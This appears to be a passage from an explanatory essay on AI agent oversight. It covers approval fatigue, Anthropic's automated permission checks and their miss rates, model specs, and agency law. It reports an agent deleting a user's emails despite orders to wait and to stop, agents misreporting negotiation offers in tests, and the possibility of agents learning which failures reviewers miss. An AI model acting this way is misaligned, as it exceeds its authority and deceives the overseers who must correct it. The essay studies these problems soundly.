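Advice that sways the overseer weakens oversight, because when the agent is wrong, the person who should catch the mistake becomes more likely to make it too. Such advice also distorts preference elicitation. Suppose 10% of clinicians would choose a plan unaided, but 30% choose it after an agent recommends it. A system that learned from the second figure would overestimate the plan's unaided support by a factor of three, because it would count the effect of the agent's recommendation as the clinicians' own judgement.

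Asking people whether they trust an agent won't reveal how much it sways their decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied an agent that argued for a particular outcome. When the agent tailored its arguments to the user's situation, it changed more decisions, although it offered no new evidence and users rated its trustworthiness and competence about the same. Copying the user's conversational style had no statistically significant effect. The paper recommends recording people's judgement before they hear from the agent and measuring how much that judgement changes afterwards.

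That works only if people have a view beforehand, and on technical choices they may not. Analysing a dataset, for example, involves many decisions that reasonable analysts would make differently. In the user study for *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), people working with a data-analysis agent rarely came up with specific alternatives to its methods on their own. One participant wanted to try a different approach but felt too "rusty" to think of one.

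An interface that showed the results of several analyses helped, and two-thirds of participants preferred it. But people used the extra results in very different ways. Seven became less certain of the answer, which is reasonable when defensible methods disagree. Five settled on the middle result, four looked for the single correct analysis, and one picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs. A choice among several results is more informative than approval of a single proposal, but it still doesn't show why the person made it.

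### An agent that didn't wait

All of this assumes the agent waits for an answer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told it to confirm before acting, but then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. In the AI Incident Database's more cautious wording, the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite commands to stop.

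Yue suspected that the size of the main inbox caused the problem. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills an agent's working memory, the software compresses the record so that the agent can continue. An instruction to wait could get lost in that step. Yue had also removed the instructions she found telling the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

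If compression was the cause, the agent could have stopped deferring without any change in its estimate of her wishes. The weeks of good behaviour were also poor evidence, because the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault. This is a single case that rests mostly on the user's own account, so it can't show how common such failures are, but two safeguards failed together for someone who works on alignment professionally. The rule about asking existed only as text in the agent's context, and the off switch was in another room. Software that refused to delete anything without a confirmation would have protected the emails even if the rule had been lost from the context.

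### Does agent design wear down oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They start with approval fatigue, in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Overseers also have to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses and its intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Developers mostly define success as speed and accuracy, so few of them design agents with the overseer in mind.

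The longer-term part of the argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are for the rare cases that need a human. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of agents. Someone who no longer writes code will find it harder to judge code, and a beginner who always uses an agent may never learn to judge it.

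Careless approvals can also affect training, because developers often treat approval as a sign that the agent did well. If an agent were rewarded for each approval, a perfect reviewer would never reward a dangerous action. Anthropic's testers would reward one 86% of the time, and testers who had seen 50 prompts would do so about 95% of the time. Training would barely discourage dangerous actions, and confident summaries that are easy to skim could raise the approval rate further. This is another example of the multitask problem, since approval is easier to measure than careful scrutiny. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss.

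Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits approval fatigue, and the number of prompts makes that explanation plausible. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe the feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. The usage records complicate the claim of decline, because experienced users interrupt more often than beginners.

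Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will learn to check agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because users seldom read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can mislead them. Nor do they think better alignment will make oversight unnecessary, since alignment training often relies on ratings from the same inattentive people. This last argument is strongest where human approval is the main training signal, and weaker where developers can test the result directly, for instance by running the code.

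### Checking fewer actions, more carefully

People who find approvals tiresome already avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Requiring people to approve every action may therefore protect them less than requiring fewer approvals.

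In its usage study, Anthropic therefore advises regulators not to require approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says they should focus on whether people can intervene when they need to. Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

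People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is the best evidence that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because a plan gives people more to disagree with and may be wrong more often. But people would be unlikely to reject 39% of plans if they were clicking automatically, and the agent learns far more about what the user wants from a rejected plan than from a long series of approvals.

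Screening commands automatically could reduce how many a person has to review. For a rough estimate, suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands has to review about 7,400 commands for each one caught. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of the real cases of overstepping. If those rates applied here, a person who saw only the flagged commands would review about five in every 1,000, and roughly one in six of those would be dangerous. People might well be more alert with so short a list, although the trial didn't test this.

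Developers could also require human approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take. However, reversible actions can still do harm before anyone notices, and the estimate relies on a model's assessment of each action in isolation.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They too want developers to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement, group related actions for review, and automate the checks that machines can do. They would add friction at important moments, for instance by having people record their own decision before they see the agent's. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency. Mitchell and colleagues differ mainly in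 thinking that better software isn't enough, and that organisations also need to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and use reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval.

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and Yue's agent had clear instructions but did something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Neither assumption would help them catch the silent defects in the Python study.

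An automated check can compare each action with the user's request, but it has to interpret that request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the check so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, whereas human reviewers usually see those messages.

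Longer stretches of unsupervised work also make each missed error more consequential. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with the new default, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as before. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Under selective checking, those reviewers would get little routine practice, which is another example of Bainbridge's irony. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic's trial did, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. The results would also give developers a measured catch rate, which an agent could use to judge how much to rely on each approval.

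## Several principals and third parties: whom an agent should defer to

Even an overseer who checks everything can approve an action that harms someone else. Suppose the folder from the earlier example is shared, and the user knows that a colleague still needs the files. Deleting it is worth +10 to the user and −20 to the colleague. A user who considers only their own interests approves, and the agent deletes the folder. The off-switch theorem still holds, because it shows only that deferring won't hurt the person who decides. Asking the user again wouldn't protect the colleague, because the user hasn't made a mistake.

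Several parties have a claim on most AI systems in use. One company trains the model, a business builds a product on it, a customer uses the product, and other people are affected by the results.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whoever creates and controls it. A system is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. In their example, Mark runs a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and he keeps running it after learning that it is making politics more polarised. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned.

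In another version of the story, the polarisation dismays Mark. The system and its effects are the same, but the system now also fails on direct alignment because it neglects something its operator cares about. Better engineering could help Mark in this version, whereas in the first he has no reason to want it.

Classifying such a failure therefore requires knowing the intended goal as well as the system's behaviour. Korinek and Balwit treat a biased tool for screening job applicants as a failure of direct alignment, because the man who built it was trying to avoid bias. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, counts a similar tool as directly aligned, because its operator's goal is efficient screening.

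Economists call the harm to others an externality, an effect on people who haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated. Social alignment requires weighing externalities, not eliminating them. Suppose Mark's current feed is worth 10 to him and does 8 worth of harm to everyone else, while a calmer feed would be worth 7 to him and do 1 worth of harm. Mark prefers the current feed, but the calmer one is better overall, with a net value of 6 rather than 2. If the law made him pay for the harm, he would switch, and the system could still follow his preferences as closely as before.

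Someone still has to decide what society wants. A perfect altruist could run the system for everyone's benefit, but Korinek and Balwit point out that an altruist who misjudges society's preferences, or doesn't notice when they change, becomes a dictator. The same objection applies to an AI system that decides for itself what is good for humanity.

Combining people's preferences is hard even when everyone states them honestly. Suppose three friends ask an agent to book a holiday:

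| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
| Ben | Berlin | Cairo | Athens |
| Cleo | Cairo | Athens | Berlin |

Whichever city the agent books, two of the three would vote to change it. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and in 1950 Arrow proved that any method of combining rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions can fail to give a consistent order, unless one person dictates the result. Rankings like these don't supply an aggregate to maximise, which is a problem for the common view, described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that a system with several principals should maximise their aggregate preferences.

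However, if all three friends put Dubai last, the agent knows not to book Dubai. Korinek and Balwit define a socially aligned system as one that never contradicts the part of the ranking on which people generally agree. Rights similarly rule out some actions and leave the rest open. Larger groups usually agree on less. For example, a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers may all welcome a system that wins customers from a rival firm, but the rival's workers would object.

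### When AI agents do the shopping

Agents can also affect strangers through prices. Hadfield and Koh consider markets in which AI agents buy on people's behalf and sometimes misread what those people want. At given prices, the agents' mistakes have the same effect as if the people had made them. These mistakes don't distort prices if the market is so large that no single buyer has much influence, and if the errors are independent and average to zero.

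For example, suppose 10,000 households each want ten bags of coffee a year, and each household's agent is equally likely to order nine or eleven. The errors largely cancel, so total demand will typically be within about 100 bags of the correct 100,000, even though every household gets the wrong amount.

Suppose all the agents run on one model, which always orders one bag too many, so demand is 10% too high. If supply is fixed, and a 1% higher price reduces demand by about 1%, the price has to rise by about 10%. If only half of the households use the agents, it rises by about 5%, and the other half, who never delegated anything, pay the higher price too. Hadfield and Koh worry about shared errors like this, such as a bias towards certain marketplaces or manipulation by a third party. Prices might then stop reflecting what people want.

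Departing from a user's wishes can also lower prices. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI system biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. To illustrate, suppose half of a seller's customers value a product at 10 and half at 4, and production costs nothing. The seller earns the most by charging 10 and selling to half of them. If every customer's agent advises against paying more than 6, the seller earns the most by charging 4 and selling to everyone, and customers who value the product at 10 gain 6 each. At a price of 7, the advice would be wrong for those customers, but the seller never charges 7. This works only while customers follow the advice. If they overruled it whenever they would gain by buying, the seller could again charge almost 10.

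In other cases, loyal agents make things worse. Pricing algorithms used by competing sellers have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. More oversight by the sellers wouldn't help, since they profit from the higher prices. Bargaining agents raise a related problem. Each principal can gain by choosing a more stubborn agent, but if both choose agents that insist on 60% of the gains, there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible race to the bottom.

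### How developers rank the principals

OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, set out whose instructions the companies' models should follow. Both rank a business that builds on the model below the AI company and above the user.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who ranks above whom | OpenAI sets boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both | Anthropic, then businesses, then users, but not strictly, because users keep some protections that a business can't remove |
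| When the model follows an instruction it disagrees with | When the choice belongs to the person, after a warning | Usually, after raising its concerns |
| When it may refuse | When an instruction crosses a boundary set higher up | When a request is seriously unethical, even if it comes from Anthropic, or crosses one of a few absolute limits |
| When it asks | When the request is unclear, or the person might regret it on reflection | When the request is truly ambiguous, and especially before a destructive action |
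| How it treats an order to stop | Complies, and may say that it disagrees | Complies, and may say that it disagrees |

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. The other four values are minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement where their instructions give no answer, which amounts to accepting that the instructions are an incomplete contract.

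*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the chain of command and the red-line principles basically unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), those principles began by declaring human safety and human rights paramount. A new section asks the model to support correction and shutdown, and to report signs that it is misaligned or that someone has compromised its oversight. The model also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

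Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character. The difference is clearest in refusals. OpenAI's model refuses mainly because someone higher up has set a limit, whereas Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse on its own ethical judgement, as a conscientious objector would. Written limits are easier for outsiders to predict and check. Judgement can cover cases that nobody wrote down, such as the vase in the robot's path, but it depends on training having produced good values.

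Neither text makes people outside the conversation principals. In both, they are people the model should avoid harming, and this protection can be weak. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level to one that users can override, though this may change little in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for deference, because the ranking of principals matters only when they disagree.

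These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they are not evidence that the models behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. In the experiments described earlier, agents from companies with and without published rules exceeded their authority or misreported offers.

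### Do the reasons for deferring hold up?

OpenAI's reason for deferring differs from the one in the off-switch game. OpenAI argues that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision.

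One way to put this into the off-switch game is to suppose that people value making a decision themselves, by an amount k. In the original folder example, with a human who errs at rate e, the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = 4 − 12e + k.

If an agent is certain the deletion is worth 10, Δ is k − 10e. With k = 2, it defers to anyone who errs less than 20% of the time. Respect for agency can therefore support deference even when the agent has nothing left to learn, but only to people who err rarely enough, unless the developer treats it as a rule rather than as one more benefit to weigh.

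Such a rule makes an agent less accurate at giving people what they prefer. Milli and colleagues' inferring agent does better than an obedient one because it overrides mistaken orders, such as an order for tea from someone who prefers coffee. An agent that follows OpenAI's approach would mention that the person usually prefers coffee and then bring what they choose. This recovers most of the lost accuracy if people respond to the reminder more carefully than they placed the order.

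Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, mainly because people can't yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgement are good enough to trust. It doesn't want that priority to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. This addresses Carey's objection, since his faulty agent was as confident as a sound one.

The argument makes most sense from the developer's side. Suppose a confident agent overrides a human's refusal, which gains 5 if the agent is sound and loses 20 if it is faulty. A developer who can't tell which it is should forbid overriding whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal (0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20). If the loss were 500, the threshold would fall to about 1%. The agent's confidence doesn't affect the calculation. Anthropic accepts that under such a rule Claude will sometimes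 defer when it is right.

Where the formal conditions for an incentive to defer fail, both companies thus rely on training the model to follow a rule instead. This is weaker than Carey's hard-coded shutdown, because the model still has to recognise the order and apply the rule.

Ranking the principals also avoids the problem of the three friends. If Ana's choice is final, the agent books Athens, and if Ana doesn't care, it asks Ben. Social choice theorists call this a serial dictatorship. It gives the agent consistent instructions, which is presumably part of its appeal, but nothing in the theory implies that the company that trained the model should come first. The argument for putting the company first is practical, since it can correct faults in every copy and bears some responsibility for what they do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why its models follow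 a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own. OpenAI also writes there that it doesn't want control of AI concentrated in a few hands, which is in some tension with one company writing the top level of the rules.

### What the law asks of human agents

Courts have much longer experience than AI developers with agents who serve several interests. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) sets out what US law requires of these agents. An agent owes the principal loyalty, so it must put the principal's interests ahead of its own in everything it does for the principal. It must also act with reasonable care, stay within its authority, and pass on relevant information it learns while doing the work.

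An agent's authority includes what it can reasonably infer it may do. Suppose someone tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions. By the same test, an agent told to wait for confirmation could not reasonably believe it was free to delete emails.

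The law also protects third parties. If an agent signs a contract without revealing that it acts for someone else, the other side can hold the agent to it. This gives agents a reason to disclose whom they represent, so the other side can judge whether that person can pay.

These rules are hard to apply directly to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to act under a principal's control, as a human agent does. The law also disciplines agents through lost pay and damages, which don't deter software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law, so it uses agency law only to analyse the problems they raise.

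Scholars disagree about how far the analogy with agency law holds. Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks the law stops being useful when speed, autonomy and opacity become most troubling. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews proposals to change the law or the systems. Lior would amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. O'Keefe and colleagues would build AI agents that refuse illegal orders even from their principals, so that nobody can use them as "AI henchmen". That would protect the victims of a crime, but it would protect the colleague who loses a shared folder only if deleting it was unlawful.

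Desai and Riedl treat the duties as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. An AI agent can buy blueberries online only if the shop's software accepts the order, so the shop can set limits that the agent can't negotiate. This works well for purchases, but less well when the other system has no reason to refuse, as when an agent with the owner's password asks an email service to delete messages. They also think developers can make software inform its principal, with little room to disobey. That is plausible for automatic logs, but less so for an agent's own account of a negotiation, given how often agents misreported offers in tests.

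They find loyalty missing from current computer science and want developers to add it to alignment training. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, instead proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, particularly in finance and health care. Its August 2026 brief, *Designing Loyalty*, warns that agents may favour the firms behind them, and that no rule requires those firms to disclose conflicts of interest. Placing the duty on companies avoids the problem of punishing software, because companies respond to penalties.

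A Canadian case shows that the law can protect people without deciding what a chatbot is. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, but a tribunal rejected this argument in 2024.

### Who counts as a principal?

The airline's customer was the chatbot's user, so in the developers' rankings he would be a principal, below the airline. Under agency law, he was a third party dealing with the airline's representative. If he had used his own AI agent to book the flight, he would have been its principal, and the airline would have been the third party. A duty of loyalty to "the user" would mean quite different things in these two cases, and a ranking that always puts the business above the user fits the airline's chatbot better than the customer's own agent.

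*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that this dependence is general. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from unequal information, or from a conflict over whose interests count. Fixing one doesn't fix the others, so a transparent system that does exactly what one group wants may still be misaligned for another. LaCroix therefore thinks one has to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is aligned in the abstract.

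LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which a system trained on past arrests suggests where to send officers. If the arrests were biased, the system's suggestions will be too. The people it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it, so in practice its principals are the police rather than the residents.

LaCroix counts people affected by a system among its possible principals. This draws attention to people the other models leave out, but it stretches the term. An agent negotiating for a buyer also affects the seller, and it can't be loyal to both. The formal results also require someone whose decision is final. Agency law separates principals, who get control, from third parties, who get protection. This seems more workable for an agent that has to decide whom to ask.

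It doesn't settle who should get control, which LaCroix regards as a question of governance that no training method can answer. He wants institutions that let affected communities contest a system's objectives and how developers evaluate it. In the policing example, residents would have a say in which data the system learns from and whether the police use it at all, since neither the system nor its overseers have any reason to ask them.
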